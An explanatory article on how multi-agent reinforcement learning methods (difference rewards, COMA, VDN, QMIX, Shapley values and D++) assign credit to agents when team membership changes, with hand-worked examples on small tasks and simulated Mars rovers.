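# Credit assignment in multi-agent reinforcement learning when the team changes size

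## Shared rewards and four ways of dividing the credit

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of several programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In the cooperative form, the agents receive a single number, the team reward, for everything they do together. This could be the number of goals a football team scores or the output of a factory. Credit assignment means working out how much each agent contributed to that number, through its actions or its presence. Most methods assume that the team keeps the same members throughout, but in practice video game characters die, robots run out of battery, new machines arrive, and some agents can start other agents. How a method handles these changes depends largely on the comparison it uses to measure each agent's contribution, which differs among the four main families of methods.

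### Learning from one shared number

At each time step an agent receives an observation and chooses an action. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing, usually a neural network that turns past observations and actions into probabilities for the next action. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor. A *value function* V(s) gives the expected return from state s. An action-value function Q(s, **u**) gives the expected return if the agents take the joint action **u** in state s and follow their policies afterwards. The *advantage*, Q(s, **u**) − V(s), is how much better that joint action is than the policies' average. Many algorithms train a *critic*, a second network that estimates one of these quantities, and use its estimates to adjust the policies.

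Designers often train a team in a simulator, where the algorithm can use the full state and every agent's action, and then run each policy on its agent's local observations. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution. The critic is needed only in training, so it can use information that no agent will have during execution.

The simplest scheme gives every agent the whole team reward, so an agent that improves its own reward also improves the team's. But the reward is a noisy measure of each agent's contribution. Wolpert and Tumer (2001) pointed out in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, a founding paper on the subject, that an agent in a large system can hardly discern the effect of its own behaviour on the reward, because so many others affect it too. As a rough estimate, if each teammate's experimenting adds an independent fluctuation of standard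 deviation σ to the reward, the noise around one agent's contribution is σ√(n − 1) in a team of n. The noise is therefore ten times as large in a team of 101 as in a team of two.

Credit assignment is also difficult in small teams. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that receive spurious rewards, earned by teammates they cannot see. It cites a 1998 result by Claus and Boutilier, in which two independent learners with three actions each failed at a seemingly trivial game because neither could distinguish the other's exploration from chance. Putting both agents under one central learner did not solve the problem in the paper's own experiments. One agent learned something useful and the other became "lazy", because its attempts to learn disturbed the first agent and lowered the team reward. The paper gives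 the example of a two-player football team in which one player has become the better scorer. The weaker player's shots turn out worse on average, so that player learns to stop shooting. The cause is a training signal that penalizes practice, although the behavior looks like free-riding because the idle player still receives the full team reward.

### Difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer's remedy was to subtract from the team reward whatever would have happened anyway. In the notation now usual, with r for the team reward, agent i receives

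$$D_i = r(s,\mathbf{u}) - r(s,(\mathbf{u}_{-i},c_i))$$

where **u**₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except i, and cᵢ is a default action that the designer picks for i in advance. The subtracted term does not depend on what i actually does. Any change of action that raises Dᵢ therefore raises the team reward by exactly the same amount, and effects of the teammates' behaviour that have nothing to do with i cancel out.

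Agents can do much better with difference rewards than with a shared reward. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari (2003) gave each of 20 items its own learning agent, which chose a bin for the item. The aim was to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents that learned from difference rewards used 3.32 bins on average, compared with 7.84 for agents that learned from the shared reward.

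If the default is a "null" move equivalent to removing the agent, the difference reward measures the effect of the agent's presence. If N is the whole team and the team value v(S) is the reward that a set S of agents would earn with no other agents present, the difference reward for agent i is v(N) − v(N without i). Wolpert and Tumer called their version the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. With any other default, the difference reward compares the agent's action with some standard behaviour and does not measure the effect of its presence.

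The choice matters in practice. In another of Wolpert and colleagues' experiments, each agent named the one music format out of four that it would not use. Setting this choice to zero meant the agent used all four formats, whereas removing the agent meant it used none. The researchers report that the zero setting outperformed removal by over two orders of magnitude. Wolpert and Tumer had a theoretical reason to expect something like this, because a default close to the agent's average move usually gives a much cleaner signal than the null move. Comparing the team with and without an agent may therefore be a poor way to teach that agent how to act, even if it best captures what the agent is worth to the team.

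A drawback is that the subtracted reward belongs to a situation that never occurred, so it has to be simulated or estimated once for every agent.

### The counterfactual baseline

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, did away with both the extra simulations and the default action. Their method, COMA, trains one central critic to estimate Q(s, **u**) and gives agent i the advantage

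$$A_i(s,\mathbf{u}) = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'_i}\pi_i(u'_i\mid\tau_i)\,Q(s,(\mathbf{u}_{-i},u'_i))$$

where πᵢ is the agent's policy and τᵢ its history of observations and actions. The sum is the counterfactual baseline: the team's expected return when agent i's action is averaged over its own policy and all other actions stay as they were. Wolpert and Tumer had already derived a payoff of this form, the Aristocrat Utility, as the best difference reward under mild approximations. They found it awkward to use, because an agent that pursues it changes its policy, and with the policy the average on which the payoff rests. In COMA that circularity does no harm. The baseline does not depend on the action the agent took, and the probabilities of its actions always sum to one, so the baseline's expected contribution to the policy update is zero. It removes noise without changing the direction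 in which the policy moves on average.

COMA compares only an agent's possible actions, so by construction its advantage Aᵢ averages to zero over the agent's own policy, whether the agent is indispensable or useless. An agent with only one available action has an advantage of zero at every step, even if the team would fail without it. This is not a problem for choosing actions, but it is a limitation when deciding whether the agent should be on the team.

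### Value decomposition

Sunehag and colleagues took another route, and made the division of credit part of the model that predicts the team's return. Their value-decomposition network, VDN, approximates the team's action value by a sum,

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{u}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde{Q}_i(h_i,u_i)$$

in which each term depends only on one agent's history hᵢ and action uᵢ. Training compares the sum with the team reward and passes the error back through the addition into every agent's network. No agent has a reward of its own at any point. In use, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own term, and because the terms simply add up, these separate choices also maximise the total.

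Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, kept this last property and relaxed the sum. In QMIX a mixing network combines the individual values into a team value Q_tot under the condition

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad\text{for every agent } i$$

so that a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's. The mixing network meets the condition because its weights cannot be negative. Auxiliary networks, called hypernetworks, produce those weights from the current state, and an agent's value can therefore count for more in some states than in others. QMIX still cannot represent exactly a task in which one agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment.

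The individual values in VDN are parts of a fitted model, not measures of each agent's contribution. Adding 5 to one agent's term and subtracting 5 from another's leaves the prediction, the training error and every agent's choice of action unchanged. Rashid and colleagues note that each individual value is strictly a utility and not a value function, since by itself it does not estimate an expected return. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023), which adapts VDN to a single agent, describes VDN's credit as depending on how well an agent's state and action predict the team's return. An agent that merely stands where the team tends to score could therefore receive a high value without having caused any goal. VDN does not compare how the team did with how it would have done if an agent had acted differently or been absent.

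### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint enterprise. It averages an agent's marginal contribution over all orders in which the team could have assembled:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what agent i adds to a set S of agents already present. The fraction in front is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. A difference reward based on removing agent i uses only the case in which i comes last.

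Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists the four axioms by which game theorists usually characterise it:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to v(N), the value of the whole team.
- Symmetry: agents that add the same amount to every set of others receive the same credit.
- Null player: an agent that never adds anything receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the team value is the sum of two separate values, each agent's credit is the sum of its credits for the two.

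The Shapley formula is the only rule that satisfies all these axioms. (Sobolev's encyclopaedia entry, *Shapley value*, gives three axioms because its form of efficiency already implies the one about null players.) Difference rewards are not guaranteed to be efficient, so their sum can be more or less than the reward the team earned.

In reinforcement learning, v(S) is hard to obtain because a team of n has 2ⁿ subsets and the algorithm usually has data on only one of them. Like earlier work, *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a network to estimate the marginal contributions and averages them over a random sample of subsets. The credits can therefore be no more accurate than the network's estimates for subsets that never played as a team.

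Ding and colleagues also mix rules, partly because agents with badly estimated contributions can otherwise go unrewarded for long stretches. They divide half of the team value equally and the other half by Shapley value. They state that in any convex game, one in which agents add at least as much to larger groups as to smaller ones, no group could do better by leaving. This does not hold in general. Suppose one agent earns 1 alone and its partner never adds anything, which is a convex game. The mixed rule gives them 3/4 and 1/4, so the productive agent would do better by itself. The equal share breaks the null-player axiom. When membership is open, whether a rule satisfies this kind of axiom affects whether an agent gains by joining a team without helping it, and whether the others gain by keeping such an agent out.

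### Where the number of agents enters

The 2017 survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* found that virtually all the work it covered assumed closed systems, in which the number of agents stays constant and all of them start together. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) still described cooperative research as mainly confined to closed settings. Each credit assignment method makes this assumption in a different part of its design.

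COMA's critic takes the actions of all the other agents as input, so its input widens as the team grows. An ordinary fully connected network's input cannot widen once training has begun. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) points out that designers must therefore size the critic for the largest possible team and fill the empty places with placeholders called absorbing states. If agents can create other agents, nobody may know the largest size, and the designer has to pick an arbitrarily large number.

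QMIX's mixing network has one input per agent, so the number of agents fixes the size of its weight matrix. VDN's sum can have any number of terms, but training fits those terms so that their total matches the returns of particular teams. If one of five agents leaves, the other four terms do not change automatically, even if that agent was the reason the others were effective.

The Shapley value depends on N, the set of agents. Adding one agent doubles the number of subsets and changes the weight on each. Someone also has to decide whether an agent that was present for half an episode belongs to N. Difference rewards need a default action for every agent, but an agent that has not yet arrived has no action to replace.

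### How membership can change

In *Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems*, Eck, Soh and Doshi (2023) distinguish three kinds of openness. In agent openness, agents enter or leave the system. In task openness, tasks appear or disappear. In type openness, agents stay but their capabilities, preferences or goals change.

Agent openness covers several kinds of change. In the mildest, the team's size varies from one episode (one run of the task from start to finish) to the next, but its members stay the same within each episode. All four formulas then make sense within an episode, and the difficulty is training one critic or mixing network for teams of several sizes.

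Agents may also leave or join during an episode. An agent that sacrifices itself for the team is gone when the reward arrives, so the algorithm must assign it posthumous credit. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (Saleh Abadi and Soh, 2025) distinguishes permanent turnover from temporary absence, because when an agent returns, the algorithm must connect its earlier actions to later rewards across a gap in its history.

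Copying an agent means adding another with the same policy and abilities, or having one participant appear under several names. Symmetry requires that the copies get equal credit, but it doesn't determine whether their total should exceed what the original got alone. The Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets of the other agents equally, can give the copies a different total from the Shapley value.

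With spawning, one agent's action adds another agent to the team. To compute the creator's difference reward over a whole episode, the designer must decide whether removing the creator also removes every agent it created. If it does, the creator gets credit for its offspring's work, and the offspring may get credit for the same work.

Exclusion means that a member or the designer keeps an agent out of the team or removes one already in it. If each member's credit depends on who else is present, excluding a useful teammate can raise another member's credit even though the team earns less.

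## A small team worked by hand: adding, removing and copying an agent

Adding an exact copy of an existing agent is one of the simplest ways to change a team. When the agents are identical and the task lasts a single step, all four kinds of credit are easy to work out by hand for teams of one, two and three. The figures for the three tasks below are illustrations computed from the definitions, not experimental results.

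Each agent either works or idles. An idle agent has no effect on the reward, so a difference reward comes out the same whether the designer removes the agent or sets its action to idling. The tasks differ only in how the reward depends on the number of workers:

- Task A pays 12 if at least one agent works. Sounding an alarm is like this.
- Task B pays 12 if at least two agents work, as with a table too heavy for one person to lift.
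- Task C pays 4 for each working agent, as when people pick fruit from separate trees.

If every agent works, the team's reward and the credit of each agent are as follows.

| Task | Quantity | One agent | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Team reward | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A | Difference reward, each | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| A | Shapley value, each | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| B | Team reward | 0 | 12 | 12 |
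| B | Difference reward, each | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| B | Shapley value, each | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C | Team reward | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| C | Difference reward, each | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | Shapley value, each | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In task A, two agents together earn 12 and either one alone also earns 12, so each agent's difference reward is 12 − 12 = 0. The Shapley value averages what an agent adds over all orders of arrival. The first agent to arrive adds 12 and any later agent adds nothing, so with two agents each has a Shapley value of 6. With three agents, each arrives first in two of the six orders, so the value falls to 4. In task B, the second agent to arrive adds the 12. With three agents, each arrives second in two of the six orders, so the Shapley value is also 4.

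Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, note that the Shapley value is the same as an equal share whenever the reward depends only on how many agents are present. All three tasks meet this condition, so the Shapley rows can be filled in by dividing the team's reward equally. Each of three working agents therefore has a Shapley value of 4 on every task. Their difference rewards are 0 on A, 0 on B and 4 on C, which are the amounts the team would lose if one of them left.

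However, the difference rewards give the correct loss only when one agent leaves at a time. If two of the three agents leave, the team loses nothing on task A but loses the full 12 on task B, even though both departing agents had a difference reward of zero on that task.

### Why difference rewards do not add up to the team's reward

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 join a team in that order. Their contributions are v({1}) − v(∅), v({1,2}) − v({1}) and v({1,2,3}) − v({1,2}). When we add these, the intermediate values cancel, leaving v({1,2,3}) − v(∅). An empty team earns nothing, so this total is the full team's reward. The total is the same for every joining order, so Shapley values, which average each agent's contribution over all orders, always sum to the team's reward.

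A difference reward treats each agent as the last to arrive. Only one agent can be last in any given order, so the difference rewards of three agents come from three different orders, and the intermediate values no longer cancel in the sum. On task A with two agents, each agent adds nothing because the other is already at work, so the difference rewards sum to 0 although the team earned 12. On task B, each agent gets the full 12 for completing the pair, so the difference rewards sum to 24. The sum always equals the team's reward only on task C, where the order of arrival makes no difference.

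Whether this matters depends on what the credit is for. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues study rules for sharing a reward among self-interested agents that choose between several jobs. They point out that under the difference reward, the best assignment of agents to jobs is always an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can raise its own credit by being the only one to switch jobs.

Credits that sum to the team's reward do not guarantee good behaviour. Suppose two agents are both working on task A and a side job worth 5 is open. The team would earn 17 if one of them moved. The Shapley value gives an agent 6 for staying and 5 for moving, so both stay. The difference reward gives it 0 for staying and 5 for moving, so one moves. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) makes the general point that agents that pursue their own private rewards can end up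 in a tragedy of the commons even when those rewards sum to the team's reward.

Some uses need shares that add up to the team's score. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided a team score among three instances of the language model GPT-5, which acted as specialists discussing cases of rare disease. They computed a difference reward and a sampled Shapley value for each specialist at each turn, and converted either set of scores into shares with an exponential formula that makes the shares sum to one. For three identical agents on tasks A, B and C, this formula gives each agent a third with either set of scores. The shares then add up, but they no longer show whether the team could spare an agent.

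Their specialists were not identical, so difference rewards and the Shapley value could give them different shares. The researchers used the credit to choose which remarks to keep as written advice for later cases. The correct disease came first in the final ranking in 40% of cases with difference rewards, 39% with a simple split based on a judge model's scores, and 35% with the Shapley value. The researchers suggest that the Shapley value shifted credit from the few decisive remarks to those that kept the discussion coherent, and that sampling only some of the orders added noise. This is a single benchmark, and a one-point lead over the simple split is only weak evidence that difference rewards work better. The Shapley version's lower score is consistent with the idea that averaging over many smaller teams blurs an agent's effect on the actual team.

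### Substitutes, complements and independent agents

The three tasks stand for three ways in which one agent's presence can affect what another contributes. For two agents i and j, and a set S of others already present, the test is the sign of

$$v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

This expression is what j adds when i is present minus what j adds when i is absent. If it is negative, the agents are *substitutes*, and each adds less when the other is present. If it is positive, they are *complements*, and if it is zero, their contributions are *independent*. With no other agents present, the expression equals 12 − 12 − 12 + 0 = −12 on task A, +12 on task B and 0 on task C.

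We can tell from the sign what happens to an agent's credit when a copy of it joins the team. On task A the original's Shapley value falls from 12 to 6, although the original and its copy still get 12 between them. On task B it rises from 0 to 6, and on task C it stays at 4. Adding a copy can change every agent's credit without changing any agent's behaviour, so a change in an agent's credit is not evidence that the agent has become better or worse at anything.

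Agents can also be complements in one team and substitutes in another. On task B, two agents on their own are complements. Once a third is working, the expression becomes 12 − 12 − 12 + 0 = −12, so the same two agents are substitutes, and the third lowers each one's Shapley value from 6 to 4. Game theorists often summarise a pair with the Shapley interaction index, a weighted average of the expression over all sets of other agents. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) interprets a negative index as redundancy, a positive one as complementarity and zero as no interaction on average. For three agents on task B, the +12 and the −12 get equal weight, so the index is zero, as it is on task C. Agents with a zero index can therefore still affect one another. What each agent adds on task B ranges from 0 to 12, depending on who else is there.

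The pattern of task A is familiar in data valuation, which measures how much each training example contributes to a model's quality. The "leave-one-out" value used there is the same as the difference reward. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) considers groups of interchangeable examples in which any single example is enough to cover the whole group. If a group has two or more members, each has a leave-one-out value of zero and a Shapley value equal to the group's value divided by the number of members, as in the rows for task A. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that duplicating an entire dataset halves the total Shapley value of the original examples, even though the trained model stays the same.

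Data valuation also shows the risk of using these numbers to decide what to remove. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) includes a small artificial dataset in which the examples fall into clusters, one of which has a single member. Only that example has a nonzero leave-one-out value, so deleting every example that scored zero would wipe out all the other clusters. Similarly, a designer who removed both of the agents with zero credit on task A would lose the whole reward. With difference rewards, the safe procedure is to remove one agent, recompute the remaining agents' credit and only then consider removing another.

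### The learning signal as the team grows

The counterfactual baseline measures an agent's choice of action and not its presence, so we need to know how the agents behave. Suppose that each works half the time, independently of the others, and that the critic is exact. The advantage of working, for agent i, is then

$$A_i(\text{work}) = r(\text{work},\mathbf{u}_{-i}) - \tfrac12\,r(\text{work},\mathbf{u}_{-i}) - \tfrac12\,r(\text{idle},\mathbf{u}_{-i}) = \tfrac12\bigl[r(\text{work},\mathbf{u}_{-i}) - r(\text{idle},\mathbf{u}_{-i})\bigr]$$

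On task A the bracket is 12 if all the teammates happen to be idle and 0 if any of them is working. In a team of n, all n − 1 teammates are idle with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The expected advantage of working is therefore

$$\tfrac12\times 12\times\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}=\frac{12}{2^{\,n}}$$

or 6 for one agent, 3 for two and 1.5 for three. In a team of ten it is about 0.012.

The average falls because the signal becomes rarer, not weaker. When all the teammates idle, the advantage is 6 for working and −6 for idling, whatever the team's size. In all other episodes it is zero and the agent learns nothing. A lone agent learns from every episode, an agent in a team of two from half of them, and an agent in a team of ten from one in 512.

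This dilution depends on the task. On task C, the expected advantage of working is 2 in a team of any size. On task B, the agent's choice matters only when exactly one teammate is working, and the expected advantage is 0 for one agent and 3 for two or three agents, then declines as the team grows. The presence of substitutes dilutes the signal, and team size matters only through its effect on them.

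Dilution is different from the noise that teammates add to a shared reward. Suppose that two agents on task A compare the team's reward with its average, which is 9. If one idles while the other works, the team earns 12, and the idle agent learns to idle more because this is above average. The counterfactual baseline gives the idle agent zero credit in that case and never pushes it in the wrong direction. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested such a correction in teams whose members act in a fixed order, giving each agent credit relative to a counterfactual baseline adapted to that order. In simple simulated teams of 16, the mean squared error of the credit was 30 times lower than when all agents received the same reward-based signal.

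Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the agent's action removes noise, but it cannot remove dilution. The expected reward for working on task A exceeds that for idling by 12 with one agent, by 6 with two and by 3 with three, and subtracting the baseline does not change these gaps.

The weak signal is partly appropriate, because three agents that each work half the time already earn 10.5 on average, leaving only 1.5 to gain. It becomes a problem if the team shrinks. While all three agents are present, the other two make up for most of the reward lost when one is idle. If two leave before training has got much further, the remaining agent still works only half the time and earns 6 on average, whereas an agent trained alone would probably have learned by then to work every time and earn 12.

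Errors in a learned critic add another difficulty. In a team of ten, a critic that overestimates the value of idling by 0.1 in every episode affects an agent's policy more, on average, than the true signal does.

### Taking an additive fit to a larger team

For value decomposition, the agents' values have to be fitted to data. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived what a sum of per-agent values converges to when it fits the data as closely as possible in the least-squares sense. If the agents choose their actions independently of one another and all observe the full state, then in a one-step task the value of action uᵢ is

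$$\tilde Q_i(u_i)=\mathbb{E}[\,r\mid u_i\,]-\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[\,r\,]+w_i$$

where the wᵢ are arbitrary constants that sum to zero over the team. Identical agents that share one network have identical values, so for them every wᵢ is zero.

When two such agents act uniformly at random on task A, the average reward is 9. It is 12 when a given agent works and 6 when that agent idles, so the fitted values are 12 − 4.5 = 7.5 for working and 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 for idling. The sum of these values cannot match the task's rewards exactly. It predicts 15 when both agents work and 3 when neither does, but the true rewards are 12 and 0.

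If a third copy is added and the values stay the same, the sum predicts 22.5 when all three agents work, but the team still earns 12. Refitting the values to three agents gives 5 for working and 2 for idling, which lowers the prediction to 15, still too high. The table compares these predictions for a team of three on task A. Its last column shows the predictions of a model with an extra term for each pair of agents.

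| Agents working | True reward | Additive fit to two agents, reused | Additive fit to three agents | Fit with pair terms to two agents, reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 10.5 | 9 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 22.5 | 15 | 0 |

Despite the errors, every agent would correctly choose to work, because working has a higher value than idling in both additive fits. The gap between the two values is 6 for two agents and 3 for three, exactly twice the expected counterfactual advantage. Wang and colleagues describe this kind of value decomposition as an implicit form of counterfactual credit assignment, and it suffers from the same dilution. The errors matter if someone uses the fitted total to decide whether to enlarge the team, because the reused values predict that a third worker will add 7.5, when it will add nothing. On task C, where contributions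 are independent, the fit gives 4 for working and 0 for idling in a team of any size, so reusing it is harmless.

If the agents have separate networks, the constants wᵢ become a problem too. Shifting value from one agent to the other is harmless in a fixed pair, but not once one of them is copied. For example, two equally useful agents might be assigned values of 12.5 and 2.5 for working. Adding a copy of the first then gives a predicted reward of 27.5 for a team of three workers, while adding a copy of the second gives 17.5.

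More representative data can correct the refitted model but not the reused one. Wang and colleagues stress that the additive fit depends on which actions appear in the data. If two agents on task A each work 90% of the time, the fit predicts 12.12 when both work, which is very close to the true value. The same fit still predicts 18.18 when reused for three workers. Data from the team's current behaviour also helps in tasks with several steps, where the fitted values become part of the targets for the next round of fitting. Wang and colleagues built a two-agent task in which values fitted to uniformly random data grew without limit. They also proved that at least one stable solution with optimal behaviour exists when the data comes from nearly current policies.

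Another possible remedy is a richer model. Deshmukh and colleagues also fit a new additive model of the team's reward to each batch of data, and show that the error in their credits vanishes when that model is exact. For a game in which the right action for one agent depends on another's, they added terms for pairs of agents. On task A with two agents, a pair term makes the model exact, with 12 for each worker, minus 12 if both work. But a model fitted to teams of two, even perfectly, has no information about how three agents interact. Three workers form three pairs, so the reused model predicts 36 − 36 = 0 for a team that earns 12. Refitted to teams of three, the model with pair terms would be off by only 1.5 for any combination of actions.

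## Rover teams: credit computed from imagined copies of an agent

In task B, the team earned nothing until two agents worked, so a lone worker's difference reward was zero. Researchers study this problem on a larger scale with the rover task, which simulates a team of robots exploring Mars. D++, a method developed for this task, credits a lone rover by calculating what the team would earn if copies of that rover stood beside it. This compares the real team with a larger one, rather than with the smaller team used by a difference reward based on removal.

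### The rover task

The map is a flat area with several points of interest, each with its own value. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer (2019), in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, describe two versions of the task. In the original version, one rover within a fixed radius is enough to observe a point. Extra observers add nothing, so the rovers do best to spread out. In the "tightly coupled" version, a point counts only if a set number of rovers observe it at the same time. If that number is two, the team reward is

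$$r=\sum_{p}\frac{V_p\,N_{p,1}\,N_{p,2}}{\tfrac12(\delta_{p,1}+\delta_{p,2})}$$

where V_p is the value of point p, and δ_{p,1} and δ_{p,2} are its distances from the two closest rovers. Each N is 1 if the corresponding rover is within the radius and 0 if not. Closer observations earn more, but a point with only one observer earns nothing.

A neural network steers each rover. Its inputs are the density of points and the density of rovers in each of four directions. If there are several types of rover, it has four density inputs for each type. The number of inputs doesn't depend on the number of rovers, so a rover can join or leave without changing the size of any other rover's network, whereas the size of COMA's critic depends on the number of agents.

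Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), who introduced the method in *D++*, point out that the rovers still get a useful learning signal only if enough of them happen to take the right action at the right time. As a rough illustration, suppose that each of 12 rovers independently has a one in ten chance of being near a given point. A rover at that point then has enough other rovers nearby about 30% of the time if the point needs three observers, but only 0.3% of the time if it needs six.

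When too few rovers have gathered to earn a team reward, removing one leaves that reward at zero. The rover's difference reward is therefore zero, the same as if it had wandered into empty terrain, even though a group can form only if some rover arrives first.

This can stall learning altogether. Rahmattalabi and colleagues trained their rovers with an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a separate population of networks for each rover. In every generation, the algorithm mutates copies of the networks, tests them in randomly assembled teams and keeps those with the most credit. If every network in a population has zero credit, the algorithm cannot favor one that drives to a point of interest over one that drives in circles.

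### How D++ works

D++ adds n copies of rover i to the scene and divides the resulting rise in the team reward by n:

$$D^{++}_i(n)=\frac{r(z\text{ with }n\text{ extra copies of }i)-r(z)}{n}$$

Here z is the actual state of all the rovers. Zerbel and Tumer note in *The Power of Suggestion* that n = −1 gives the ordinary difference reward. Adding −1 copies means removing the rover, and dividing by −1 reverses the order of subtraction, which leaves r(z) − r(z without i).

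The algorithm uses both kinds of credit. If m is the number of observers a point needs, it works as follows for each rover:

1. Compute the difference reward.
2. Compute D++ with m − 1 copies. If the result is no higher than the difference reward, use the difference reward.
3. Otherwise, try one copy, then two, and so on up to m − 1. Use the first D++ value that is higher than the one before it, counting the value for no copies as zero.
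4. If no value is higher than the one before it, use the difference reward.

Suppose a point needs three observers and is worth 12, whatever their exact distance, and only one rover is there. Removing the rover leaves the team reward at 0, so its difference reward is 0. Adding one copy of the rover also leaves the team reward at 0, but adding two raises it to 12. D++ divides this increase by the number of copies, so the rover receives 12/2 = 6. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of rovers at the point.

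| Rovers present | Team reward | Difference reward, each | Credit under D++, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by the number of copies makes the credit rise as the group nears completion. Once three rovers are present, further copies add nothing, so the algorithm uses the difference reward instead. A fourth rover gets no credit from either calculation, so it has a reason to go elsewhere.

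The search stops at the first rise, so it does not always find the number of copies with the highest credit. For example, a lone rover might be in range of two points, one worth 3 that needs two observers and one worth 12 that needs three. A single copy raises the reward by 3, so the algorithm returns a credit of 3. Two copies would have given a credit of (3 + 12)/2 = 7.5.

### How well it works

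Rahmattalabi and colleagues compared D++ with two baselines, learning from the team reward and learning from difference rewards. They used four settings:

| Robots | Points of interest | Observers needed at each point |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 3, all robots identical |
| 12 | 10 | 6, all robots identical |
| 9 | 15 | 1 of each of three types |
| 9 | 15 | 3 of one type and 1 of each of two others |

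The researchers report that D++ outperformed both baselines, which struggled when the task needed more observers or several types of robot. The first two settings have the same number of robots and points, so comparing them shows most directly the effect of changing only the required group size. The researchers did not vary team size separately, or add or remove real robots during a run. The experiments are therefore evidence that imagined teammates help a fixed team learn to form groups, but they do not test whether the resulting policies still work when the team's membership changes.

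D++ also needs more computation than difference rewards. With 12 rovers and a requirement of six observers, difference rewards take 12 extra reward calculations per scene, each leaving out one rover. D++ can take six per rover, or 72 in all, with one calculation leaving out the rover and five adding from one to five copies of it.

These calculations take little computation in the rover task because the reward depends only on where the rovers are, so the program can put copies in the same place as the original and apply the formula again. In a task where real copies would block the road or drain a shared battery, the designer would have to simulate those effects too. Without a simulator or a known reward function, the designer would need a learned model that can predict rewards for teams larger than any in its data. Such predictions can be badly wrong, as the additive fit from two workers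 on task A was.

### When the imagined partners never arrive

Unlike difference rewards, D++ can give an agent more credit for an action that does not raise the team reward, because the action also determines where the agent's copies appear.

Suppose a rover must choose between two points that each need three observers. Two rovers are waiting at the first point, which is worth 12, and one is waiting at the second, which is worth 15. Under difference rewards, the rover gets 12 for going to the first point and 0 for going to the second. Under D++, it still gets 12 for the first point but gets 15 for the second, because one imagined copy of the rover would complete the group there. The rover therefore gets more credit for choosing the second point, even though the team earns nothing there unless another rover arrives.

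Zerbel and Tumer discuss a similar problem in a task where agents surround a polygon, with one agent watching each side. Under D++, an agent needs five imagined partners to get positive credit at a hexagon and two at a triangle. Five real partners are much less likely to arrive than two. Dividing the credit by the number of copies favours the triangle, but an agent would still get more credit at a sufficiently valuable hexagon.

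Zerbel and Tumer's remedy is an outside supervisor, such as a person, who prefers some joint actions to others. The supervisor can suggest useful partners at the triangle and "null partners" at the hexagon. Null partners contribute nothing, so the D++ credit at the hexagon falls to zero. In Zerbel and Tumer's tests, teams with suggestions settled on the desired behaviour more reliably than teams without. The supervisor must know which groups are realistic, which D++ alone does not take into account.

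It matters even more if the team shrinks. Suppose breakdowns leave only two rovers, both at the point that needs three observers. Each still gets a credit of 12, because one imagined copy would complete the group. If they went to a point that needs two observers and is worth 8, they would get 8 each. D++ therefore gives them more credit for a point they can no longer observe than for one they can. Limiting the copies to the number of real rovers that could still come would fix the problem in this example. But if a replacement is on its way, giving credit for waiting may be the right choice.

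### Partners of other types

A copy of the same rover doesn't help if a point needs one observer of each type. Dixit and colleagues replaced exact copies with imagined partners whose types each rover learns to choose. The rover records which types have produced positive credit and is more likely to pick those again. It also estimates its uncertainty, so that it keeps trying types it has little evidence about.

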